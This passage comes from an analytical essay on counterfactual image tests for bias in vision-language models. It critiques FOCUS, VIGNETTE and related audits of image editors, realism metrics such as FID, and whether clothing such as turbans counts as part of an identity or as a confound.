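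Even the significant results are less secure than their p-values suggest, because the tests treat every combination of photograph and biography as a separate unit, although each occupation has only eight photographs. Each photograph appears with 50 biographies, so an accidental smile in one photograph affects 50 recommendations.

### How much else changes in FOCUS

FOCUS's headline accuracy of 97.9% is the share of a subset of pictures in which GPT-4o recognised both the intended race and the intended gender. It shows that the requested change is visible. Chen and colleagues separately examined, in several ways, whether anything else changed.

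They first compared each edited picture with its source. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it, which is good evidence that the edits concentrate on the face. But the rest of the picture is usually much larger than the face. If these are averages per pixel, as they appear to be, and the face fills a tenth of the picture, more than half of the total change lies outside the face (0.022 × 0.9 is about 0.020, and 0.141 × 0.1 is about 0.014). Much of this change may be harmless, such as slight differences in colour or sharpness across the whole picture.

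A stricter approach is to check every picture against a limit. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic version. Software marks the region the instruction refers to, then compares colours, edges and local structure before and after the edit. A picture passes only if it changed enough inside the region and very little outside it.

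Whether small background changes affect the answers depends on the tested model. Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) measured this in *GeoBiaset* for models that guess where a photograph was taken. They used an editor from the FLUX.2 family to insert people of seven races into 329 real scenes, and the editor measurably altered the backgrounds. For GeoCLIP, one of the models, inserting a person cut the share of guesses within 2,500 km of the right place from 81.9% to 55.3%.

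They then blacked out the inserted person and the same shape in the original photograph. Accuracy was 72.7% on the edited pictures and 73.4% on the originals, so the altered background accounts for only about 0.7 of the 26.6 points lost, or 1.9 if the patch is grey instead of black. They estimate that another 8.5 points come from the person covering part of the scene, 8.4 from the face and 9.0 from the rest of the person. That last part includes clothing, which the editor may match to the person's race even when the prompt does not mention it.

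These figures are reassuring about backgrounds, but they average over all seven races, and a background change that differs by race could matter more in a comparison between groups. The equivalent test in FOCUS would be to cover the face in all ten versions and ask the same questions again. Any systematic difference that remained between groups would have to come from outside the face.

Background tests can't detect changes within the face, such as a different expression. Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model label each face as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1% of the pictures, the expression differed from the most common one among the versions of the same photograph. They removed these pictures and repeated the analysis of whom to ask for directions. The ranking of the groups hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94), but the win rates moved by 6.9 percentage points on average.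 That is not negligible, since win rates on this question were on average 18 to 29 points from an even split. The three labels also can't capture subtler differences, such as a slightly warmer or more tired look.

Another concern is that a woman's face on a man's body may look odd. To check whether this caused the salary gap between men and women, Chen and colleagues split the multiple-choice results by whether the edited gender matched the original person's. The gap was 0.112 for matching pictures and 0.148 for mismatched ones. They conclude that mismatch is not the main cause.

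But the split removes the control that FOCUS was built to provide. In the matching group, all the men come from photographs of men and all the women from photographs of women, so clothes and backgrounds can again differ by gender. In the mismatched group the sources are swapped, so clothes and backgrounds can differ by gender there too. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of either gap comes from the mismatch.

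The most worrying check used a second editor, OpenAI's gpt-5-image, on two photographs from each occupation. For GPT, Gemini and Qwen, Chen and colleagues counted the occupations in which the gap on each multiple-choice question had the same direction with both editors. For gender, the directions matched in all occupations for two of the six combinations of model and question, in two-thirds for another, and in only half, the rate expected by chance, for the remaining three. For race, the share of occupations with matching directions ranged from half to all.

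Much of this disagreement is probably noise, since there were only two photographs per occupation. Chen and colleagues stress that the overall distributions of answers changed little and that gaps appeared with both editors. But a gap whose direction depends on the editor is poor evidence of the tested model's bias for or against a group.

Individual answers can also change when a picture is altered in a way that adds no information about the person. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the pictures left to right, 18% of the salary answers and 9% of the education answers changed, though the gaps between groups did not change significantly. Editing may have a similar effect, which sham edits could measure.

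### Unrequested changes by image editors

FOCUS depends on an editor that makes only the requested change, and makes it to the same degree for every group. Two audits from 2026 suggest that current editors don't reliably do this.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six image-editing models on sequences of four instructions about celebrities' hair, accessories or pose. A vision-language model recorded eight features of each face before and after every edit. On average, the editors made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. For example, a request for a new hairstyle often changed the hair colour too. Nano Banana, the predecessor of the editor used for FOCUS, made 14 per 100 on one set of faces and 19 per 100 on the other.

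Unrequested changes were more common on men's faces, especially those of dark-skinned men, and were usually more common on older faces. If the same holds for edits of race and gender, pictures of some groups will contain more artifacts than pictures of others. But part of the difference may come from the measurement. Two of the eight features are beards and moustaches, so more can change on a man's face, and the model that recorded the features agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time.

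The second audit, *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, February 2026), looked at race directly. It used 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. The researchers applied 20 prompts to each portrait with three open editors, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, which gave 5,040 outputs. Half of the prompts specified an occupation, such as senior executive or cleaner, and half specified a condition or situation, such as using a wheelchair, ageing by thirty years or standing near a priority seat. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

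Two vision-language models compared each output with its source and rated the skin as lighter in 62% to 71% of outputs, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. The models also rated whether the person's race seemed to have changed. The table shows the share of outputs rated as at least ambiguously changed, by the person's race in the source portrait.

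| Editor | White | East Asian | Southeast Asian | Latino | Black | Middle Eastern | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1.3% | 9.6% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 17.9% | 18.5% |
| Step1X-Edit | 0.0% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 11.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.7% | 5.4% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 6.7% | 12.1% | 8.8% |

Every editor almost always preserved the race of white people. The editors differed in which other groups' race they changed more often, so switching editors could move the artifacts from one group to another.

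The headline figures for how often the editors lightened skin are probably too high. Seo and colleagues had people rate 500 of the outputs on the same five-point scale, where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher numbers mean lighter skin. The average human rating was about 3.2 for each editor, while the average ratings from models were between 3.5 and 3.6. People saw only about a third as much lightening as the models' ratings indicated, although the human ratings also differed significantly by race.

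Brighter lighting in the new settings may explain some of what both saw. Seo and colleagues report no sham edits, so it is also unclear how much the editors would lighten a portrait when the prompt requests no change. Each race has only 12 portraits, so their particular lighting and skin tones may have influenced the results.

The audit shows a risk for edits like those in FOCUS but does not measure it. Seo and colleagues asked for roles and conditions, and skin tone changed as a side effect. Chen and colleagues used a different editor and asked for a change of race, naming the target group in the prompt. An explicit request for a Black woman may largely prevent unwanted lightening.

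Any remaining lightening could affect the comparison in two ways. Lighter skin in all pictures of Black people would make them look more like the white versions and probably shrink the measured gap. The editor might also lighten skin by different amounts depending on the occupation shown. If it gave Black CEOs lighter skin than Black cooks, the gaps for these occupations would differ even if the tested model treated them alike. Checking that GPT-4o still classifies the person as Black would not rule out either problem. A tester would have to compare skin tone across occupations within each group.

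Seo and colleagues also tried adding a description of the person's appearance before the original instruction. A vision-language model wrote the description from the portrait, covering skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features in plain terms, such as "deep brown skin with warm undertones", without naming a race. They report that on FLUX.2-dev, the race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for white people. Edit success fell by 0.43 points on a separate five-point scale, meaning the editor made the requested change less fully.

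The reported improvements can't all be right. They average about 0.87 points across the seven groups, but the average score before the change was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62. Human ratings also showed less unwanted change with the descriptions, so the direction of the effect is credible, but its size is unknown.

A tester who edits race could adapt the idea only in part. In the prompt, they could describe the original photograph's expression, hair, apparent age and lighting in the same words for every group, but they could not tell the editor to preserve skin tone, which has to change.

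## What control costs in realism, and when clothing is part of identity

Holding the scene constant makes a measured gap easier to interpret, but Raj and colleagues object that it also makes the pictures less realistic and less representative. How much this matters depends on what "realistic" means. A picture has photographic quality if it looks as though a camera took it. It is plausible if the things in it go together. A man welding metal in a swimsuit is implausible however sharp the image. A whole set of pictures is representative if clothes, rooms and expressions occur about as often with each group as they do in life.

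Realism includes photographic quality, plausibility and representativeness, and most methods of control reduce only one or two of them. Editing a photograph mainly risks lowering its photographic quality. Requesting the same clothes for every group hardly affects photographic quality, but it reduces representativeness whenever the groups dress differently in real life. Its effect on plausibility depends on the garment, since a shirt looks ordinary on anyone but a dress looks unusual on a man. Generating people and rooms separately, as Rezaei and colleagues did, removes any link between who people are and where they spend their time. A strict filter can raise photographic quality but lower representativeness, because it may discard images of people who look unusual for their group.

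An implausible combination may also change a model's answers by itself. *World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on pictures of food. Accuracy fell by 14% when the pictures included cultural backgrounds, and the models gave inconsistent answers about identical foods in different contexts. The study did not test judgments of people, but a tester who balances backgrounds by placing Sikh men in Shinto shrines may partly measure how the model handles an odd scene.

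### What realism scores measure

Sirotkin and colleagues estimated how much realism their method loses. They automatically scored real web photographs, versions of those photographs with only the exposed skin redrawn, images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the photographs' captions, and *SocialCounterfactuals*.

| Score | Better when | Real photographs | Skin-only edits | Stable Diffusion | *SocialCounterfactuals* |
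|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Higher | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Aesthetic Score | Higher | 3.76 | 3.61 | 3.79 | 4.49 |
| Image Reward | Higher | −2.12 | −2.20 | −1.41 | −2.11 |
| FID | Lower | – | 17.02 | 32.59 | 54.86 |
| KID | Lower | – | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.045 |
| CMMD | Lower | – | 0.359 | 0.250 | 0.496 |

The first three scores come from models trained on human ratings. They are as high or higher for both fully generated sets as for the real photographs, although real photographs should score highest on any measure of resemblance to photographs. Sirotkin and colleagues suspect that the scores depend too much on local detail and don't capture the meaning of the scene. A simpler explanation is that they measure which pictures people like. HPS and Image Reward also depend on how well a picture fits its caption, which probably favours pictures generated from captions over web photographs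 whose captions match only loosely.

The other three scores compare whole sets of pictures. For the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, a network called Inception-v3 turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. The network learned these features by sorting photographs into the categories of a collection called ImageNet. Let μ₁ be the average of the real pictures' features and Σ₁ their covariance, which describes how much the features vary and which ones vary together. With μ₂ and Σ₂ for the generated pictures,

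FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same averages and covariances score zero. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) criticises FID for combining quality and diversity in one number, so a bad score does not show which of the two is at fault. FID is nonetheless still the most popular measure of its kind, according to *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026).

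The skin-only edits have a low FID partly because most of each picture is an untouched photograph. *SocialCounterfactuals* shows people in particular occupations, so some of its large distance is probably due to different subject matter. The fairest comparison is between the skin-only edits and the Stable Diffusion pictures, because both derive from the same web collection. The edits score better on FID and KID, which both use Inception features, but the Stable Diffusion pictures score better on CMMD, which uses CLIP features.

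Kabra and Balakrishnan, in *F?D*, examined how the choice of features affects the measured distance between sets of faces. They generated 1,427 plain faces and made altered versions that each differed in one attribute, such as skin tone, wrinkles or a hat. They then mixed plain and altered faces in different proportions and measured the distance between the resulting sets. With Inception features, hats had the largest effect, while wrinkles, frowns and chubbiness had very little. Blurring the eyes in real photographs also made hardly any difference. CLIP features responded to every change tested. Kabra and Balakrishnan acknowledge that the altered faces were not perfect counterfactuals, but the blurring experiment doesn't have that weakness.

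These blind spots are a problem for bias tests. A generator could give one group frowns or blurred eyes with almost no change in FID. A set with more turbans and hijabs than the reference photographs would probably get a worse FID, even if every picture were flawless.

Other studies support this. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues matched the mix of ImageNet categories in the generated and real sets, which substantially lowered FID without improving the pictures. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment* (2023) compared automatic scores with human judgments and found that scores based on Inception features correlated strongly with those judgments only on CIFAR10, a collection of simple pictures.

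*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested image generators and editors on depictions of six countries and found that repeated editing made the pictures less faithful to the culture they were meant to show. Expert raters noticed the decline, but conventional scores stayed flat or improved. The small losses in the table are therefore weak evidence that skin-only editing does little harm, because they concern photographic quality, while the objection from Raj and colleagues is mainly about whether the pictures still show the intended identity.

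### Clothing that makes an identity visible

Raj and colleagues give the examples of a Sikh wearing a turban, a Muslim woman wearing a hijab and a disabled person using a wheelchair. A tested model can respond to a man as a Sikh only if something indicates that he is one, and no facial feature shows religion. Without the turban, the model may identify him only as a bearded South Asian man. If it then treats him like a Hindu man of similar appearance, that is no evidence that it treats Sikhs fairly. Giving everyone a turban does not solve the problem, because a man meant to be Christian would then look Sikh too. In both cases, the measured gap between groups may shrink because the tester has removed the visible difference in religion from the images.

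The model could still respond to the word "Sikh" in VIGNETTE's answer options, but a text test could measure that without any pictures.

The same argument applies to much of VIGNETTE. Its identities include wealthy, poor and rural people, and an image can't identify a man as wealthy without showing some sign of wealth. Many identities were hard to recognise even though clothing and settings were free to vary. When annotators tried to match labels to the people in paired pictures, Raj and colleagues counted the religious identities as distinguishable in only 125 of 161 pairs. The tested models also did poorly at identifying Sikhs, even with turbans. Standardising the clothes would probably have made both results worse.

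### Whether dress belongs to race and religion

Social scientists have been having a version of this dispute for longer, mostly about race. In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) quote the statistician Paul Holland's maxim, "No causation without manipulation." A researcher can randomly assign a drug but not a person's race, so it is unclear what an effect of race would be.

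Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that race is a bundle of elements rather than a single fixed trait, and that researchers can study some of these elements separately. A summary quoted by Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. Sen and Wasow propose two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue and measures their response. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one element.

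On this view, if neighbourhood and status are part of race, a tester can't assume that everything in a picture outside the face is a confound. But the two designs work by separating these elements, and a test that changes face, clothes and kitchen together doesn't separate them.

Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, doubted that such studies manipulate race at all, suggesting that they may only change the conditions in which people encounter and understand it. This is less of a problem for a bias test, because a generated person has an appearance but no ancestry or upbringing. A face swap tests the effect of perceived traits instead of actual ones, as Greiner and Rubin (2011) recommend in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*.

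But perceiving someone's race may involve more than perceiving a face. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, discuss a prosecutor who reads a file and decides whether to charge the person arrested. Researchers usually define the effect of race as

E[Y(D = Black, X = x) − Y(D = white, X = x)],

where E is the average over cases, Y the decision, D the race that the prosecutor perceives, and X all the "non-race" features of the case. The formula leaves open what belongs in X. If the prosecutor's perception of race includes beliefs about social status, those beliefs are part of D and should vary with it. Holding them fixed would be a "bad control", one that removes part of the effect under study. If status is separate from race, letting it vary creates a confound. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point to experiments in which distinctively Black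 names also led people to form beliefs about social status and criminal records.

They argue that every test for discrimination depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and that researchers should state and defend both. They do not conclude that researchers should stop testing. For image tests, the corresponding choice is whether clothing belongs to D or to Z in the gap formula. The term γ(p₁ − p₀) is contamination if clothing belongs to Z, but at least some of it is part of the effect being measured if clothing belongs to D.

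Raj and colleagues accept a version of the point about fairness. They say a lower score for Black people than for white people may indicate racial bias, while the same gap between teenagers and adults, in a task such as giving a presentation, may reflect a difference in skill. No formula can make that distinction for the tester. *Causal agnosticism about race* recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause at all, because the conditions for inferring causes are often not met in this case. A tester who takes this view can still report how a model's answers differ between two carefully described sets of pictures, without calling the difference an effect of race.

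### The case for controlling clothes and settings

A developer cannot learn what to fix from a test in which everything varies between images. If a model scores Sikh men lower as cooks, the cause may be the turban, the face, a darker kitchen or a less cheerful expression. Each cause would call for a different response, and the last two might be unrelated to the men being Sikh.

Turbans, hijabs and wheelchairs are also much better examples than the typical association, because many people in these groups wear or use them. Raj and colleagues use them to defend uncontrolled backgrounds and lighting as well, but lighting does not mark anyone's religion or nationality. Their argument justifies leaving only a few specific features in place.

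Many features that generators add are stereotypes. The examples in *Exposing Blindspots*, which include pictures from FLUX, show Kenya with wildlife, Nigeria as a safari destination, wrongly styled Indian weddings, and a mixture of Chinese and Japanese aesthetics. VIGNETTE's example, the keffiyeh, is a doubtful marker of Muslim identity because it is a Middle Eastern garment and most Muslims live elsewhere. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that some identities are difficult to depict without stereotypes or approximations.

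To decide whether a feature is part of an identity, a tester can ask whether members of the group wear or use it, and whether viewers need it to recognise the group. A wheelchair meets both criteria for wheelchair users, but it is less suitable for representing disabled people in general, many of whom do not use one. A keffiyeh may help viewers guess that a man is Muslim, but most Muslim men do not wear one. A garden or a dim kitchen usually meets neither criterion, so a tester can keep the setting the same across groups without losing the identity.

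The weakest part of the defence is the claim that the images show how people really dress, because the generator's clothing rates are not estimates of real ones. Supporting that claim would require data on real people, such as a count of what they wear at work, and images that match the data.

### A suit and two different questions

Part of the disagreement disappears once a tester states which question the test is meant to answer. A test can measure how the model responds to a face when everything else is the same, or how it treats members of a group in their usual clothes and surroundings. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

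A suit shows the difference well because people of any group can wear one. In an invented example, a model gives members of group A a hiring score of 50 without a suit and 60 with one. Members of group B get 52 without a suit and 62 with one. The generator puts suits on 70% of group A and 40% of group B, but among real applicants the rates are 30% and 50%.

| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Gap |
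|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in a suit | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| Everybody in a suit | 60 | 62 | −2 |
| The generator's suit rates | 57 | 56 | +1 |
| Real applicants' suit rates | 53 | 57 | −4 |

The model has a small bias against group A's faces, and real applicants from group A would do even worse because fewer of them wear suits. A test with the generator's usual pictures would show a preference for group A, so it would measure neither the model's response to the faces alone nor how real applicants would fare.

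Controlling the suits is therefore worthwhile, and it makes the images only slightly less plausible. Once the tester has pictures of both groups with and without suits, they can use the same scores to answer both questions. For the first, the tester compares people in the same clothes. For the second, they weight the scores by real clothing rates, though good figures on how different groups dress at work may be hard to find. The tester also has to check that the requested suits appear, since Stable Diffusion drew them less often on women than on men in the audit by Zhang and colleagues.

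In the last row of the table, two points of the gap come from faces, which should not matter for hiring. The other two come from suits, and people disagree about whether an employer may reward formal clothes when one group wears them less often. Deciding how much of the gap is discrimination therefore requires the kind of judgment that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to make openly.

### A turban

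The same design largely fails for turbans, because changing the clothing also changes the religion that the picture shows. The design would need pictures of Sikh and Christian men, each with and without a turban. Many Sikh men do not wear one, so a picture of a bareheaded Sikh is plausible, but it may contain nothing that shows he is Sikh. A Christian in a Sikh-style turban will look like a Sikh to most viewers and probably to the model.

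If every Sikh man in the test has a turban and no Christian man does, then p₁ = 1, p₀ = 0, and the measured gap is β + γ. No statistical adjustment can separate the two terms, because turbans and religion never vary separately in the pictures. The meaning of β is also doubtful here, since it would be the response to a Sikh appearance without its most visible part.

A tester can still ask a narrower question with the first of Sen and Wasow's designs, which treats the turban as a cue. The pictures would show the same man in the same kitchen, once with a turban and once without. Because a model might react to any head covering, a third picture should show him in another kind, such as a woollen hat. If the turban lowers his hiring score by 6 points and the hat lowers it by 2, about 4 points are specific to the turban. Some of that difference may still come from the turban's colour or size, so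 the test should include several turbans and several hats.

Testing a model with an image of a Sikh man in a turban measures how it treats a man who is visibly Sikh, so it would be wrong to subtract the turban's effect as a confound. A recruiter who rejects a man because of his turban disadvantages him for his religious dress, whatever the recruiter thinks of his face. But a tester can hold the kitchen, lighting and expression constant without making the man any less recognisable as a Sikh.

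Sen and Wasow's second design also applies. Men in turbans may or may not wear suits, so a tester can measure whether a suit raises their scores as much as it raises other men's. Other clothes can be compared fairly even when the groups' headwear doesn't overlap.

### Cultural setting as the variable under test

The usual approach is to change the person and keep the scene, as FOCUS aims to do by editing the face in a photograph. The dataset described in Thoughtworks' *Cultural counterfactuals* instead keeps the person and changes the scene. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) explain why: physical appearance alone does not reliably reveal someone's culture, so viewers often have to interpret the surroundings.

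The makers generated 7,200 pictures of people with FLUX.1, covering combinations of race, age and gender. They took the settings from real photographs without people, because a generator might get cultural details wrong. They then used the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext to place each person in several settings.

| What the setting indicates | Settings per person | Sets | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
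| Religion | 6 | 5,163 | 30,978 |
| Nationality | 8 | 2,669 | 21,352 |
| Income | 3 | 2,499 | 7,497 |

Each picture had to pass two filters. The first required a CLIP similarity of at least 0.85 to the original person and at least 0.75 to the original setting. For the second, software removed the person, and a Qwen vision-language model had to identify the setting from what remained. The makers regenerated pictures that failed, often with a new background photograph. The second filter keeps settings recognisable, but it may favour the most typical mosque or the most obviously poor home.

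For questions with numerical answers, such as a recommended salary or rent, Thoughtworks gives this measure for each setting c:

D_c = (1/|S|) · Σ_s (X̄_s − X_{s,c}),

where S is the collection of sets, X_{s,c} is the model's answer for the person in setting c, and X̄_s is the average answer for the same person across all settings. A positive value means that the setting lowers the answer. Because each person serves as their own comparison, a group difference in faces cannot produce the result.

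Five open models gave more than nine million responses. The image background affected the salaries and rents they recommended, but the direction of the effect varied between models. The most toxic responses disproportionately concerned particular religions and low-income settings. Some of these differences may be fair. Recommending a lower rent for someone outside a modest house may be a sensible reading of the picture, but recommending a lower salary for someone outside a mosque is much harder to defend.

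Thoughtworks overstates its case when it writes that a salary difference between a mosque and a church isolates the setting as the only cause. The editor can change a person's lighting, pose or expression to suit the scene, and an image with a CLIP similarity of 0.85 could still be missing the person's smile. The mosque in one photograph may also be grander or brighter than the church in another. Using many photographs averages out chance differences like these, but not differences that recur across a whole category.

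Howard and colleagues used the dataset to study which moral, ethical and political values models attribute to people. They first measured how much a model's list of values changed between settings. For each pair of settings, they divided the number of values the two lists shared by the number of distinct values across both. They then averaged the results and subtracted the average from 1. For ethical values in religious settings, LLaVA-1.6 appeared more sensitive to religion than Qwen2.5-VL, scoring 0.79 to 0.60, but its lists varied almost as much when the setting stayed the same. This random variation accounted for at least 98% of the apparent sensitivity of LLaVA-1.6 and another model, Molmo. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-VL's sensitivity came from the setting.

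Some real differences were large. The ethical values that Qwen3.6 attributed to the same people had a warmth score of 0.93 in Christian churches and 0.52 in Hindu temples. If a test leaves the background to the generator, researchers could easily mistake a difference this large for a response to the person.

Howard and colleagues also compared the models' answers with self-reported values from the World Values Survey. Survey respondents with lower incomes endorse authority more, but all six models attributed more authority-related values to people in wealthier settings. When the researchers replaced the picture with a written description of the setting, this reversal weakened on average but persisted in three of four models. Image artifacts cannot explain the reversal in the text-only test, though they could contribute to its greater strength with pictures. The comparison is coarse because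 each correlation uses only about three income levels.

The effect of a setting also depended on the demographic group of the person pictured. Gemma 3's ordering of the income settings agreed with the survey in 85% of comparisons for Black people and 19% for Middle Eastern people, where chance would give 50%. Howard and colleagues suggest that some models attribute faith, family and deference to Middle Eastern people whatever the setting. But a model that ignored the setting should score near 50%, so 19% looks more like a reversed order. They also checked whether poor image editing could be responsible and found that the pictures of Middle Eastern people were the most faithful of any group. If the result holds up, a single number cannot describe how a background affects scores across groups.

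## Checking results against a second generator and real photographs

Testers who can't hold every visual feature constant can repeat a test with pictures from another source and see whether the gaps change. Raj and colleagues did this for VIGNETTE with a second image generator and with real photographs. They present the results as evidence that VIGNETTE measures more than the artifacts of one generator.

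### A second generator

For the first check, Raj and colleagues made 100 paired pictures of people cooking with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They reused the identities from a sample of 100 FLUX.1 pairs, asked the same decision questions, and tested three open and two proprietary models.

Raj and colleagues judged the results broadly consistent with those from FLUX.1. For example, the models rarely selected Chinese or Russian people, whichever generator made the pictures. But they give no correlation or other measure of agreement. Their claim that Argentinians "remain consistently under-selected across models" does not fit the FLUX.1 results, in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed about Argentinians. The sample is also small. A hundred pairs show 200 people, so if they cover even half of VIGNETTE's 167 identities, each identity appears fewer than three times on average.

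Even a perfect match would leave the main question open. Let Δ_A be the difference in suit rates between two groups in generator A's pictures, and Δ_B the same difference for generator B. In the additive model, where β is the tested model's response to appearance and γ its response to a suit,

gap_A − gap_B = (β + γΔ_A) − (β + γΔ_B) = γ(Δ_A − Δ_B).

Subtracting one generator's gap between groups from the other's cancels out the tested model's response to appearance. Equal gaps therefore show either that both generators have the same imbalance in how often they draw suits on each group, or that the model ignores suits. They do not show that the imbalance is zero, because if both generators draw suits more often on the same group, and by the same amount, a model that favours suits will show the same gap with both, even if it ignores faces.

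Generators are likely to share imbalances because many learn from similar collections of web pictures. Park and colleagues found stereotyped religious symbols, such as a white shirt and tie for a Mormon, in a study of generators from OpenAI and Google. A second generator can rule out a quirk of FLUX.1, such as darker kitchens for one group, but not a stereotype that both generators learned. Disagreement between generators is more informative, because if their gaps differ by more than chance, at least part of one gap depends on the pictures.

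Wang and colleagues ran a larger check for VLBiasBench, whose original pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL. They made 7,900 new pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. In one of their tests, a model writes a story about the person in the picture, and software scores the story's sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The bias score is the highest group average minus the lowest. The ranking of 15 models by this score hardly changed with the new pictures, and its correlations with the original ranking were between 0.968 and 0.996 for race, gender and religion.

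However, a ranking can stay the same while the gaps change a lot. LLaVA-1.5-13B had the smallest religion gap of the 15 models with both new generators, but its gap was 0.074 with FLUX.1 and 0.036 with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The score also doesn't show which group a model favours. A model could get the same score if it wrote the happiest stories about Hindus with one generator's pictures and about Jews with the other's. The check supports using VLBiasBench to compare models, but it provides much weaker evidence about which groups a model favours.

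Results from two generators can match and still differ from results with photographs, as they did for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 in the in-context learning experiment by Xiang and colleagues.

### VIGNETTE's results on photographs

VIGNETTE's second check used photographs from PATA, a collection of about 4,900 web images that Seth and colleagues published in 2023. Raj and colleagues selected pictures related to cooking or programming and paired different people doing the same activity. The people were men and women from five groups: Black, Caucasian, East Asian, Hispanic and Indian. Five models answered the decision questions about these pairs and about a matching set of generated pairs. This gave 100 selection frequencies for photographs and 100 for generated pictures, one for each combination of the ten identities, two activities and five models.

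The mean absolute difference between the two was 2.93 percentage points, and the largest was 50. The mean signed difference, in which positive and negative differences cancel, was 0.03 points. Raj and colleagues conclude that the generated pictures closely match the photographs overall, apart from a few outliers.

The signed average makes the match look better than it is. The table below adds up the published figures for each model. A positive total means the model selected people more often in generated pictures.

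| Tested model | Frequencies that agree within 0.01 points | Largest difference | Total signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 20 of 20 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 of 20 | 40.00 | +40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16 of 20 | 50.00 | −145.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 20 | 6.25 | +20.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 7 of 20 | 12.51 | +87.6 |

LLaVA-1.6's differences add up to −145 points, and those of the other four models add up to about +148.5. The average is close to zero only because these totals nearly cancel, so it is not evidence that each model behaves the same way with photographs and generated pictures.

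The individual figures are stranger, because 76 of the 100 agree to within rounding (0.01 points). Different pictures should produce some variation even if the tested model has the same biases on both sets. Apart from LLaVA-1.6's figures and one of GPT-5.2's, all the frequencies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that each is based on 48 answers. If those answers were independent and as likely to favour the identity in one set as in the other, the two counts would match exactly only about one time in ten, but they match in 60 of 80 cases for the four models other than LLaVA-1.6.

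Two other details make the similarity between the results for real and generated pictures more surprising. Raj and colleagues report a sampling temperature of 0.7, which lets a model's answers vary between runs, so even the same picture could produce different counts. They also complain that real photograph collections contain unintended activities, wrong labels and stock-photo artifacts, which should have made the two sets of results differ more.

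### Possible reasons for the exact matches

Many of the figures may match because the names in the answer options determined the choices. If a model always chooses "Indian man" over "Black man" as a cook, it will give the same answer whatever the picture shows. The photographs and generated pictures would then produce the same counts, and their agreement would be almost no evidence about generator artifacts. This is an inference from the figures, since Raj and colleagues do not discuss why so many of them match exactly.

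VIGNETTE's left/right test gives this explanation some support. When Raj and colleagues removed the names from the answer options, some identities' selection frequencies changed sharply, a few of them extremely, although confusion between left and right could also have caused this.

Raj and colleagues add that disparities between identities remained without the names. Those disparities are better evidence that the model is responding to the picture, but a tendency to choose the person on one side could still contribute. VIGNETTE's image counts imply that each pair of pictures exists in only one left-right arrangement. A model that tends to choose the person on the left will therefore favour identities that often appear there. Raj and colleagues shuffled the answer options, but this does not remove the effect.

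Text alone can produce bias. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B read introductions such as "Hi! I'm a woman." and then wrote a story. Its gender bias score was 21.43, compared with 27.32 for the related vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which received the demographic information through pictures. The models also differ in training, so the gap between the scores does not isolate the effect of the pictures.

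But names alone can't explain the choices of Llama 3.2, the model whose 20 figures all match. When Raj and colleagues compared its choices with and without pictures in the main benchmark, it chose British, Scottish, European and Hispanic people more often with pictures, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people more often without them. Having a picture may affect Llama 3.2's choices even though the picture's details rarely do, but that would be odd, and the experiment did not test it.

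The other possible explanation is a reporting problem, such as some answers appearing in both sets of results. The tables do contain irregularities. GPT-5.2's only mismatch is for East Asian men programming, with 3.75% for photographs and 43.75% for generated pictures. A share of 3.75% is not a multiple of 1/48, but 43.75% is, so the photograph figure is probably 43.75% with its first digit missing. The published summary still counts this as a real 40-point difference.

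LLaVA-1.6's cooking results have a different irregularity. With generated pictures, it selected Hispanic people in 100% of comparisons, Indian people in 75%, Caucasian people in 50%, East Asian people in 25% and Black people in none. The order was the same for men and women. With photographs, the figure for Black people rose to 50%, but no other group's figure fell. That is impossible if the model must choose one person from each pair and every pair appears equally often, because each extra choice of a Black person means one fewer choice of someone else.

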